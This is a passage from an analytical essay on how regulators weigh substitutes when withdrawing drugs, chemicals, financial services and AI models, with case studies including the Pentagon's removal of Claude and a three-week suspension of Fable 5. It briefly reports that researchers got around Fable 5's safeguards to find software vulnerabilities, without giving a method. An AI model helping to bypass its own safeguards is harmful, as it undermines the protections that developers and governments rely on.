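The alternatives were the same after those 15 months, but the evidence had changed. The makers checked about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found no confirmed cases beyond the three they already knew about, which gave a rough risk of one in 1,000. The FDA could also require every patient to enrol in a monitoring programme. When the EU's regulator reassessed natalizumab in 2010, the risk was similar, at about one in 1,000 after more than two years of use. Bouvy and colleagues list the result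 of that review as a change in the conditions of sale.

Efalizumab is a good comparison because it could cause the same infection. In Canada, it received its first serious warning in December 2008 and was withdrawn 62 days later, according to Lexchin's dates. Psoriasis patients had other drugs, so the two cases fit the claim well. But multiple sclerosis is also the more disabling disease, so severity could explain the same difference.

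The maker of alosetron, a bowel drug, stopped selling it in November 2000. Many patients wrote to the FDA that nothing else had worked, and in June 2002 the agency allowed it back only for women with severe symptoms who had not responded to other treatment. The agency thus made the lack of an effective substitute a condition of the drug's return. Alosetron had not become easier to use safely. Onakpoya and colleagues identified no adequate way to monitor for or prevent the bowel damage it could cause.

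Another bowel drug, tegaserod, took much longer to return to the market. Its maker withdrew it in March 2007, after pooled trials showed heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 13 of 11,614 patients on the drug and 1 of 7,031 on a placebo. The rate was about eight times as high on the drug, but there were only 14 events in total. Tegaserod returned in 2019, for women under 65 without heart disease. Other drugs for the same condition had become available by then, which may have made its return less urgent.

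Returns like those of alosetron and natalizumab are unusual. Only 4 of the 83 drugs in the study by Onakpoya and colleagues came back in the country that first withdrew them. Many patients who lost the other 79 may also have felt that nothing else worked. Nobody has compared how many alternatives existed for the drugs that returned and for those that didn't, so alosetron and natalizumab show that a lack of alternatives can help reverse a withdrawal, but not that it usually does.

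### Many alternatives and no withdrawal

Propoxyphene, a weak opioid painkiller, is the strongest counterexample to the view that good substitutes are enough to get a product withdrawn. It went on sale in the US in 1957 as Darvon, and by the 1970s critics were asking the government to ban it because of overdose deaths. Doctors could prescribe paracetamol, anti-inflammatory drugs, codeine or other opioids instead, and trials had found that adding propoxyphene to paracetamol gave little extra relief. Britain announced a phased withdrawal in January 2005. In January 2009 FDA advisers voted 14–12 against keeping the drug on the market, but that July the agency let it stay with a stronger warning and ordered a study of its effects on the heart.

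The study showed that propoxyphene could disturb the heart's electrical activity even at normal doses. The FDA asked for the drug's withdrawal in November 2010, 53 years after its launch. As with Vioxx, alternatives had been available all along, and the withdrawal followed new evidence.

The earlier deaths had probably been easier to tolerate because they were overdoses. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* reports that drugs that killed through overdose were withdrawn an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with 4 years for drugs that killed at ordinary doses. A regulator can blame an overdose on the patient, or hope that a warning will prevent the next one. After the heart study, regulators could no longer defend keeping the drug on those grounds.

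The painkiller metamizole (dipyrone) had just as many alternatives and an even more erratic history. The first recorded death was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, but Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Other countries kept it and changed the label. One disputed explanation for the difference is that its main danger, a collapse in white blood cells, occurs more often in some populations than in others. Price may also matter, because poorer countries find it harder to restrict a cheap drug when the alternatives cost more. That would fit the claim about substitutes for some countries, but it can hardly explain Sweden's reversals.

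On 23 September 2010, the EU's regulator recommended suspending rosiglitazone because of its risk to the heart, while the FDA restricted it. Pioglitazone and older diabetes drugs were available in both places. Rawson adds that New Zealand withdrew rosiglitazone, while Canada and Australia restricted it.

Under the US restriction, new patients could get rosiglitazone only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they had decided with their doctor not to take pioglitazone. Both regulators therefore considered substitutes, but they reached different decisions about whether to keep the drug for the few patients the alternatives did not suit.

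The evidence was ambiguous. The FDA's own drug safety board voted only 8–7 to keep rosiglitazone on the market in 2007, Marchione reported, and by 2010 officials were asking outside scientists how much weight to give non-randomised comparisons. In 2013, after a reanalysis of data from a large trial found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs, the FDA moved to lift most of its restrictions. This suggests that the disagreement in 2010 was mostly about how dangerous the drug was.

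A later European case fits the claim better. In 2011 the EU's regulator reassessed pioglitazone, by then the last drug of its kind on the EU market, because of a possible link to bladder cancer. It kept the drug on the market under changed conditions. The lack of a similar drug may have influenced the decision, but the cancer risk was also small and uncertain, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

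### Weighing the rival explanations

Strength of evidence explains the cases that the availability of substitutes cannot, especially propoxyphene, Vioxx and rosiglitazone. But it is a poor general rule, because regulators often act on weak evidence. In the review of 462 drugs, Onakpoya and colleagues found that 71% of withdrawals were based on case reports, though the share fell to 35% for drugs launched since 2000. In their study of 83 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, the number of deaths before withdrawal ranged from 1 to 1,300 and was unrelated to how quickly the drug was withdrawn.

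Part of the answer may be that some harms are easier to attribute to a drug than others. Sudden liver failure is rare, so a few cases among people taking a new drug are alarming. Heart attacks are common in older people whatever they take, and it took a placebo-controlled trial to settle the argument over Vioxx. Withdrawal seems to depend on whether anyone can still plausibly attribute the harm to something other than the drug.

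Ease of repair also explains withdrawals well, if repair includes managing a drug's risk. Onakpoya and colleagues judged that 62 of the 83 drugs left no reasonable option except to revoke the licence. Only 10 had an adequate way to monitor patients. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. The FDA tried to manage this risk by revising the label in 1995, 1998, 1999 and January 2000 to warn against dangerous combinations with other drugs, but doctors kept prescribing those combinations. General US sales ended in July 2000, after reports of 341 rhythm disturbances, 80 of them fatal.

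Outside medicine, too, the possibility of repair can keep a product from being replaced by a substitute. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 even though airlines had few spare aircraft. Because a fix was in prospect, the grounding was a suspension rather than the end of the model. Carmakers recalled tens of millions of Takata airbags, but many drivers had to keep using theirs until replacement parts arrived.

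Liability alone can lead a manufacturer to withdraw a product. The maker of a morning sickness drug containing doxylamine stopped selling it in 1983, when it faced lawsuits claiming that the drug had caused birth defects. Later research disproved the link, and the treatment returned to the US in 2013, as Bindel and Seifert recount. For the 30 years in between, the US had no approved drug for nausea in pregnancy. There was neither good evidence of harm nor an approved substitute, so neither can explain the withdrawal. But liability doesn't always lead to withdrawal. Rosiglitazone's maker also faced many lawsuits and kept defending the drug, perhaps because withdrawing it could have looked like an admission of fault.

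A maker's revenue from a product is a weak predictor of whether the product will be withdrawn. Merck gave up Vioxx despite its large sales, while propoxyphene, an old, cheap drug sold mostly as a generic, stayed on the market until 2010. Revenue may have more influence earlier, when a company decides how to interpret a warning sign or whether to pay for another study. Withdrawal is also easier when the maker owns the substitute, as with terfenadine.

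Of the rival explanations, campaigning by organised users is the hardest to separate from a lack of substitutes, because people seldom campaign for a product they can easily replace. The lack of alternatives to alosetron and natalizumab probably influenced the regulator through such campaigning. But campaigning isn't enough by itself to bring a product back, since patients also testified in favour of coxibs in 2005 and Vioxx never returned.

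Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general ranking. Substitutes matter most when people already accept the danger and have run out of ways to manage it, as with terfenadine in 1997 and troglitazone in 2000. They also affect who gets an exception when supplies run short. When people still dispute whether the danger is real, even many substitutes seem to make little difference, and a product can stay on sale for decades.

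| Case | Substitutes | Outcome | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terfenadine | Loratadine from 1993, fexofenadine from 1996 | FDA proposed withdrawal in 1997 | The maker owned the replacement |
| Troglitazone | Older drugs; two close relatives in the US from 1999 | Withdrawn in Britain in 1997, in the US in 2000 | The FDA read early warnings more permissively |
| Ranitidine | Many | Removed in 2020 | Contaminant formed in storage |
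| Rifampin | Few | Allowed above the usual limit | Greater need, short treatment |
| Abbott ordinary formula | Similar products, too little capacity | Recalled in 2022 | Victims were infants |
| Abbott specialised formula | Very few | Partly exempt, then released case by case | Greater need |
| Natalizumab | Few | Returned after 15 months | Better evidence, monitoring |
| Alosetron | Few for severe cases | Returned in 2002 for women | Organised patients |
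| Propoxyphene | Many | Sold in the US for 53 years | Deaths blamed on overdose |
| Rosiglitazone | Much the same in the EU and US | Suspended in the EU, restricted in the US | Conflicting evidence |
| Doxylamine for morning sickness | No approved drug | Gone from 1983 to 2013 | Liability |

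## Rules that ask whether an alternative exists

In most of the cases so far, regulators could choose whether to consider substitutes. Some laws require them to, either by banning a dangerous product unless nothing can replace it or by protecting it until something can. Where such a law applies, premise 1 is true by statute, because the decision-maker has to compare the product with what its users would have instead. People can still dispute what counts as an adequate substitute, and who loses when nobody can tell whether one exists.

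### Essential uses of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, solvents and spray cans. In 1992 its members agreed that developed countries would stop making and importing CFCs by January 1996, except for essential uses. The test is in UNEP's *Decision IV/25* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme). A use is essential only if:

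1. it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and
2. there is no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

The treaty requires both that a use be needed and that it have no good alternative. These conditions were hard to tell apart with Philips' ventilators, but the treaty treats them separately. A trivial use fails the test even if nothing can replace the chemical, and so does a vital use that has a good alternative.

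A country that passes the test can get new CFCs only if it has also taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing stocks, including recycled ones, are too small or too poor in quality. Governments nominate the uses they consider essential. An expert panel then advises on how much of the chemical to allow, for how long, and how to bring in alternatives as soon as possible. Each exemption lasts one year.

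### Removing an asthma inhaler

One of the most important exemptions was for metered-dose inhalers, which used CFCs to spray asthma drugs into the mouth. In the US, the FDA keeps the list of medical products that may still use such chemicals. Its conditions for taking an inhaler off the list are in eCFR's *Use of ozone-depleting substances in foods, drugs, devices, or cosmetics*:

- At least one CFC-free product with the same active ingredient is on the market. Patients take it the same way, for the same condition, and find it about as convenient. If the FDA has approved two or more separate CFC products with that ingredient, there must be at least two CFC-free ones.
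- Supplies and production capacity are enough to meet patients' needs, or will be.
- There is adequate data from the product's use in the US since its launch.
- The CFC-free products and other available treatments adequately serve the patients who medically needed the old inhaler.

This rule comes close to the six conditions for a good substitute. The requirement that production "will exist" covers timing, data from use can reveal faults, and the rule's last condition can account for patients who can't afford the new inhaler or won't use it. The rule covers switching cost least well, because it treats it mainly as a matter of convenience.

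The big test was albuterol, which patients inhale during asthma attacks and which can save their lives. By 2005 two CFC-free versions had been on sale for more than three years, and the FDA decided in *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005) that they were good enough. The difficulty was capacity, because the manufacturers expected demand for about 50 million inhalers a year and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was making about 300,000 at its US plant. GSK told the FDA's advisers that it would need 12 to 18 months after a final decision to reach 30 million. It later promised that capacity by the end of 2005, as did 3M, which made the other CFC-free inhaler. GSK also said it would reconsider its expansion if the FDA set a much later withdrawal date.

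So the spare capacity did not exist yet, and much of it would exist only if the FDA decided to remove the old inhalers. The decision therefore helped create the substitutes, whereas in the claim under examination, a decision-maker responds to substitutes already on the market. A regulator that waited for 50 million inhalers to appear before setting a date might have waited a very long time.

The FDA did not simply trust the manufacturers, who had an obvious interest in an early date because generic CFC inhalers cost about $13.50 and theirs about $39.50. The manufacturers had also given no construction schedules or training plans, so the agency could not judge how long any delay might be. It set the date at 31 December 2008, three years later than they wanted. It also refused to count a third CFC-free inhaler, on sale since December 2004, because there was too little experience of its use.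 That was cautious, since the maker had said its Irish plant would soon be able to produce 50 to 60 million CFC-free inhalers a year, though not necessarily all albuterol or all for the US.

The FDA was less concerned about price. It estimated that uninsured patients would pay about $95 more a year and that sales might fall by 1% or 2%, but it did not believe that patients would have to stop treatment. It relied partly on the manufacturers' programmes of free inhalers and discounts, which it admitted would have to grow. A speaker suggested reserving some CFC inhalers for an emergency, but the FDA replied that under the Clean Air Act a use is either essential or not.

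The rules also let the FDA remove a product from the list if no substantial technical barriers prevent a CFC-free version. The FDA (2007) proposed removing epinephrine inhalers, which Americans could buy without a prescription, on this ground, and their exemption ended on 31 December 2011. But the fact that a CFC-free version could be made did not mean that patients could buy one, and a CFC-free version of the best-known brand, Primatene Mist, was not approved until 2018. Prescription inhalers were available throughout, but they were little help to people who bought epinephrine because they had no doctor.

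### Lead chromate and the burden of proof

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, includes a list of especially hazardous substances that nobody may sell or use after a set date without an authorisation. If an applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled, the European Commission must grant one, even if there are alternatives. Without that proof, the Commission may grant one only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives.

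Alternatives therefore become decisive only after the applicant fails to show that the danger is under control, much as they did with terfenadine. REACH also requires the Commission to consider whether switching to the alternative would reduce the overall risk, which guards against regrettable substitution.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) addresses cases where the evidence about alternatives is unclear. Manufacturers used two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, to make bright, durable paint for things like bridges, cranes and warning signs, but the pigments can cause cancer and harm reproduction. In 2013 DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling them for six uses. Alternatives were on the market, but the Commission considered none good enough because it would accept no loss of performance.

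The Commission authorised all six uses in 2016, wherever only these pigments could provide the performance needed. It also required the company's customers to report by mid-2017 on whether alternatives were available. In other words, it gave permission first and asked for much of the evidence afterwards. Sweden challenged the decision and won in the EU's General Court in 2019. The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice upheld the central findings:

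- The applicant has to show that no suitable alternative is available, and the Commission has to check.
- The Commission may tolerate negligible uncertainty, but if more than that remains, it has to refuse.
- It cannot authorise a use and find out later whether the use was necessary.
- It cannot insist that an alternative perform just as well in every respect, because hardly anything would ever be replaced.

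The last finding matters beyond paint because almost any product is irreplaceable if its substitute has to match it exactly. Vioxx would have counted as irreplaceable by that standard, since no older painkiller combined the same relief with the same effect on the stomach.

Sweden's victory did not take the pigments off the market. Under REACH, a company that applies for authorisation in time may keep selling until the Commission decides. Cancelling the authorisation put DCC Maastricht back in that position and removed the authorisation's limits, such as a cap of 2,100 tonnes a year on the yellow pigment. The Commission had told the lower court that cancellation would stop sales, but admitted on appeal that this was wrong. The Court of Justice therefore ruled, almost six years after sales were supposed to end, that the flawed authorisation would stay in force until the Commission made a new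 decision.

### What happens in doubt

The law can put the burden of proof on the seller and still leave the product on sale for years, because the burden has no effect until someone decides the case. A separate rule determines whether the product can be sold in the meantime, and the regimes differ on both.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | If doubt remains | Until someone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
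| Montreal Protocol exemption | A government: the use is necessary and has no feasible alternative | Other members can refuse | The exemption runs out after a year |
| US inhaler rule, removing a product | Whoever petitions for removal: the substitutes are adequate | The product stays | The product stays |
| REACH authorisation without adequate control | The seller: no suitable alternative exists | Refusal, unless the doubt is negligible | Sales continue if the seller applied in time |

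One way to judge these choices is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an adequate substitute exists. Removing the product when there is no substitute costs L, and keeping it when there is one costs K. Removal has the lower expected cost when (1−p)L is less than pK, which means when

p > L/(L+K).

p has to exceed 95% if wrongly removing the product is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, but only 5% if the reverse is true. The US inhaler rule resembles the first case, since a patient without a rescue inhaler could die, while another year of CFC inhalers does little further damage to the ozone layer. REACH resembles the second, which seems reasonable for road signs, where a mistaken refusal means duller paint. But REACH puts the same burden on companies that use hazardous chemicals to protect aircraft parts from corrosion, where a mistaken refusal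 could have far worse consequences.

The FDA takes a looser approach to medical devices. Its 2016 guidance, *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability, Compliance, and Enforcement Decisions*, applies when a device is faulty or its maker has broken the rules. Among many other factors, it lists whether the device meets a need that other devices or treatments do not, and whether action could cause a shortage. The guidance is not binding, gives the factors no fixed weights and assigns no burden of proof. The FDA can therefore let patients keep a faulty device while the maker repairs it, as it did with Philips' ventilators. It accepted higher contamination limits in scarce drugs for similar reasons. With this flexibility, it is harder than under REACH for an outsider to tell whether substitutes decided the outcome.

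### Rewarding the indispensable

All these rules give a company a reason to make its product hard to replace. If a dangerous product can stay on sale because it has no alternative, the company may gain more from making customers dependent than from making the product safer. It can also exaggerate how much customers need the product, because it usually knows more than the regulator about what they could use instead, and customers have little reason to object if switching would cost them money.

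The lead chromate case gives this worry some support. Yellow road markings were among the uses said to need the pigments, but two EU countries and Norway told the Commission's committee that nobody used lead chromate for road markings on their territory, and one of the EU countries had banned it 20 years earlier. The committee still voted 23 to 3 for the authorisation, with two abstentions.

Defenders of the rules can reply that exemptions expire and that applicants must plan how to replace the substance. A company that expects to lose its exemption has less to gain from defending it, and its rivals have a reason to invest. The Swedish Chemicals Agency welcomed the lower court's ruling for this reason in *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), saying that companies should benefit from being ahead in replacing hazardous substances. The European Chemicals Agency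 (ECHA) noted that after the ruling it had to ask whether suitable alternatives exist in general, not only for the applicant. If alternatives exist but don't suit the applicant, the applicant has to submit a substitution plan. The plan must include a calendar of actions, according to *Translating the judgment on lead chromate authorisation into action* (2019) by the environmental law group ClientEarth.

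The inhaler record suggests that setting a final date matters more than having exemptions expire each year. The US had requested and received one-year exemptions annually since 1994, and in 2002 the treaty's members were still noting the slow transition "with concern". In 2003 they decided that a developed country would get no more exemptions unless it named a date after which it would stop requesting any for albuterol. The US set its date less than two years later. A yearly review is easy to pass if the only test is whether patients still depend on the product, because they always do if nobody has had to prepare them to switch.

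A substitution plan can also leave it unclear whether an alternative will ever arrive. ClientEarth's *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021) describes such a plan in an application to keep using MOCA, a hazardous chemical used to make polyurethane. A short exemption also doesn't make up for weak evidence of need. The law firm Keller and Heckman concluded from the European rulings that the Commission cannot accept a flawed application and compensate with an earlier review. So the reply works only when somebody checks the plan and the date is believable.

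### Preparing a substitute in advance

Financial regulators require firms to prepare for the loss of a supplier before anyone has found anything wrong with it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. They have to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house, and test the plan. They must be able to leave without disrupting their business or lowering the quality of service to clients.

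The exit strategy also makes it easier for an authority to act. If a provider that the EU has designated as critical does not deal with a serious risk, Article 42 lets national authorities order financial firms, as a last resort, to suspend their use of the service. The authorities must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. The law therefore links withdrawal to preparation in the order that the inhaler case suggests, with the regulator creating the substitute before relying on it.

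A bank's plan to switch to an alternative may pass its own test and still fail in practice. For example, ten banks could each name the same rival as their alternative, even if that rival could take on only two of them.

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, scores the world's largest banks to decide how much extra capital they need. One fifth of the score is for substitutability, or how hard a bank would be to replace, measured by its share of payments, underwriting, trading, and assets held in custody for clients. Payments and custody each count for a third of the substitutability score, and underwriting and trading for a sixth each.

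Suppose a bank has 21% of custody, 6% of payments and 3% each of underwriting and trading. Weighted, these shares give a substitutability score of 7% + 2% + 0.5% + 0.5% = 10%, or 1,000 basis points, which would add 200 points to the bank's overall score. But the committee caps the substitutability score at 500 points, so it adds only 100. The bands that set the extra capital are mostly 100 points wide, so the cap could move this bank down a band.

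The score measures less than its name suggests, because market share shows how many customers would need another provider but not whether rivals could take them. A bank that handles 20% of payments may be easy to replace if other banks have spare capacity and customers can move quickly, while one that handles 5% may be nearly impossible to replace if no other bank serves its market.

The Basel rules' incentive is better than their measure of substitutability. Under REACH, a company gains from being irreplaceable because it may keep selling, whereas the Basel rules require a bank that seems hard to replace to hold more capital, which is expensive. This doesn't remove the danger of the bank's failure, but it gives the bank no reason to claim to be indispensable.

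### Financial regulators and AI providers

DORA's duty to plan an exit should already cover many AI services. A model that a bank uses over the internet would normally count as a technology service, so a European bank that relies on one for a critical function needs a tested plan for losing it. This holds even if the bank buys the model through another software company, although it may then not know how much it depends on the model's developer.

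AI developers are mostly outside direct supervision. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), EU authorities designated 19 critical technology providers in November 2025, including Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. AI companies had apparently expressed interest in joining the scheme.

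Those criteria include substitutability, which DORA defines better than the Basel score does. Article 31 refers to the lack of real alternatives, even partial ones, and to the cost, time and risk of moving data and work elsewhere. But the power to order firms to suspend a critical provider's service does not directly cover specialist AI developers until the authorities designate them as critical. No regulator appears to have published a substitutability score for these developers.

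Britain is at a similar stage. The FCA, one of the country's financial regulators, reports in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came under supervision on 13 July 2026. It says designation depends on whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence. According to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026), regulators can require these providers to test how they would cope with a disruption, while banks remain responsible for their own backup plans. Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but they are on the list as cloud companies.

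Other regulators have only given advice or asked questions. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank has recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions. In *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*, Pape (2026) reports that New York's regulator wants firms to find out where several critical functions depend on one provider. Some large buyers, including the Pentagon, have moved to several AI suppliers anyway.

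### Withdrawal under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives authorities wide powers to withdraw AI, and the articles that create those powers do not mention alternatives or require anyone to find out what users would do without the product. Under Article 79 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the rules must require the company responsible to correct it, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

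The availability of substitutes could still matter indirectly. EU authorities must act proportionately, going no further than necessary, so a provider challenging an order in court could argue that a sudden withdrawal would harm users who had no alternative. The Commission can also hold talks with a model's provider before making a request, and accept binding promises to reduce the risk instead, which leaves room for a gradual withdrawal. But someone has to raise the issue, and that is most likely to be the provider, which has the most to gain from exaggerating its users' dependence.

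The deadline for AI systems is also short compared with the time it can take to prepare a substitute. American asthma patients had three years and nine months between the albuterol rule and the end of CFC inhalers, while a company with an unlawful AI system may have three weeks. A bank with a well-tested exit plan might be able to switch to a substitute in that time, but DORA does not require hospitals, schools or software companies to have such a plan.

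## Replacing one AI model with another

A company with 15 working days to stop using an unlawful AI system will probably look first for another AI model. Three episodes from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on the half of premise 5 that concerns rival models. The Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude from its networks, a US government order took Anthropic's two newest models offline for almost three weeks, and OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users were attached to. These are imperfect tests, because none involved a known serious defect in a model that many people depended on.

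### The Pentagon removes Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in Air Force Times. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that until early 2026 it was also the only large language model publicly known to be running there. Staff used it to search and summarise intelligence. Palantir, a defence software company, had built Claude into Maven, a system that supplies militaries with intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets.

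The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February an official said that the department might cut ties with Anthropic altogether, but would first need "an orderly replacement" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). So at least one official was comparing Claude with what the military would have instead, as decision-makers do according to premise 1.

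The US government ordered its military to stop using Claude before a replacement was ready. On 27 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave the military about six months to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been discussing a smooth transition with the Pentagon so that troops would not lose important tools during major combat. Within hours of the formal blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks.

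This is evidence that a relied-on product can be withdrawn before its users have an adequate alternative. The lack of one seems to have affected how Claude was withdrawn rather than whether it was, since the military got six months' notice and kept using it in operations against Iran. The regulator also set the date for withdrawing CFC inhalers before much of the capacity to make the substitute existed.

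An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, finding it reasonable given Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority cited Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. The Pentagon was therefore giving up Claude partly because it feared losing it without warning. The case is in one way easier than a true safety withdrawal, because the Pentagon did not claim that Claude was defective and a rival could remove the supposed danger by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

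### Between a few minutes and eighteen months

Early estimates of how long the replacement would take varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies security software to the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

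The estimates cover different jobs. Engineers can install a new model quickly, but security reviewers have to approve the changed system before anyone can use it with classified material. Palantir would also have to choose another model and then rebuild parts of its software before that approval, because Maven used many prompts (written instructions to the model) and automated sequences of tasks that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

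Many users did not want to switch. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated tasks. Others had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

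That bet shows a problem with open-ended suspensions. It makes sense for users who expect the product back to put off switching, but that leaves them without a working substitute if it doesn't return. Contractors faced the same choice between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it.

More than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from those three companies as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The military stopped using Claude in October, just over seven months after the order and more than a month past the deadline.

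The replacement was much faster than Saunders had expected. Pressure from leadership may have shortened the reviews, and OpenAI had signed its deal at the start. The Pentagon may also have left some rebuilding for later, since "transitioned" need not mean that everything works as well as before.

Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok far faster than either (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was not a neutral source, because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic. But he and the contractors who praised Claude in March could both have been right at the time they spoke, because AI companies release new models every few months. A substitute that is worse at the start of a phase-out may be better by the end, which could not have happened with the painkillers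 that replaced Vioxx.

Another official gave a less favorable account, telling Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home made it possible to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the lack of tools around the models on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their inbox. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much the military lost by giving up Claude in particular.

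Michael also said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, he said, troops would have been stuck with it.

### Whether Claude was still in Maven

Accounts conflict about when the military stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In October the BBC reported, citing several sources, that the military had kept using Claude until the start of that month, including in operations against Iran.

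Much of the October coverage is based on the BBC report, including *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The article reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, and that a former official said such tools are not plug-and-play and are painful to remove. It also describes the work Claude was still doing, which included sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets.

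That sounds like Maven, but 吳 refers only to the military's main intelligence and data systems. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had moved Maven while Claude remained in other classified systems. Those systems would have been part of Michael's last 10%. Different parts of the military also moved at different times. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps was already saying on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven.

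*Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the change had not disrupted operations. Sankar should know, but Palantir's contracts related to Maven could be worth more than $1 billion, and suppliers seldom say publicly that their product got worse. The BBC's sources were anonymous. Without a published comparison of error rates or speed before and after the change, we can conclude only that the military completed it and no visible breakdown followed.

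### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but had much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Americans could have kept using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

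Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day.

This suspension, unlike the Pentagon case, was over a danger in the model itself, and it took effect within hours. It disrupted users little because all other Claude models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the older model many customers were already using. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is the number who could have used it, and hardly anyone can have come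 to rely on it after three days. The research firm Forrester thought the direct loss was limited because companies hadn't had time to build Fable 5 deeply into their systems.

Forrester's judgement appears in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which also tracked activity on the marketplace OpenRouter. The table shows weekly traffic in tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write.

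| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillions of tokens) | Anthropic | GLM | DeepSeek | MiniMax | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the release | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| 9–15, release and suspension | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 11.3% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and it would surely have won customers anyway. MiniMax lost 4.3 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, more than Anthropic's 3.1, although nobody had suspended any of its models. The zeros for GLM can't be quite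 right, because the same analysis gives daily figures for an older GLM model that amount to nearly 2% of traffic.

Anthropic's token volume on OpenRouter held up better than its share. It rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the release to 5.95 trillion in the week of the release and suspension, then fell to 5.6 trillion by the end of the month. Even with its best model suspended, Anthropic was still processing more tokens than before that model's release. Most users who had tried Fable 5 probably went back to another Claude model, although the data do not track individual customers.

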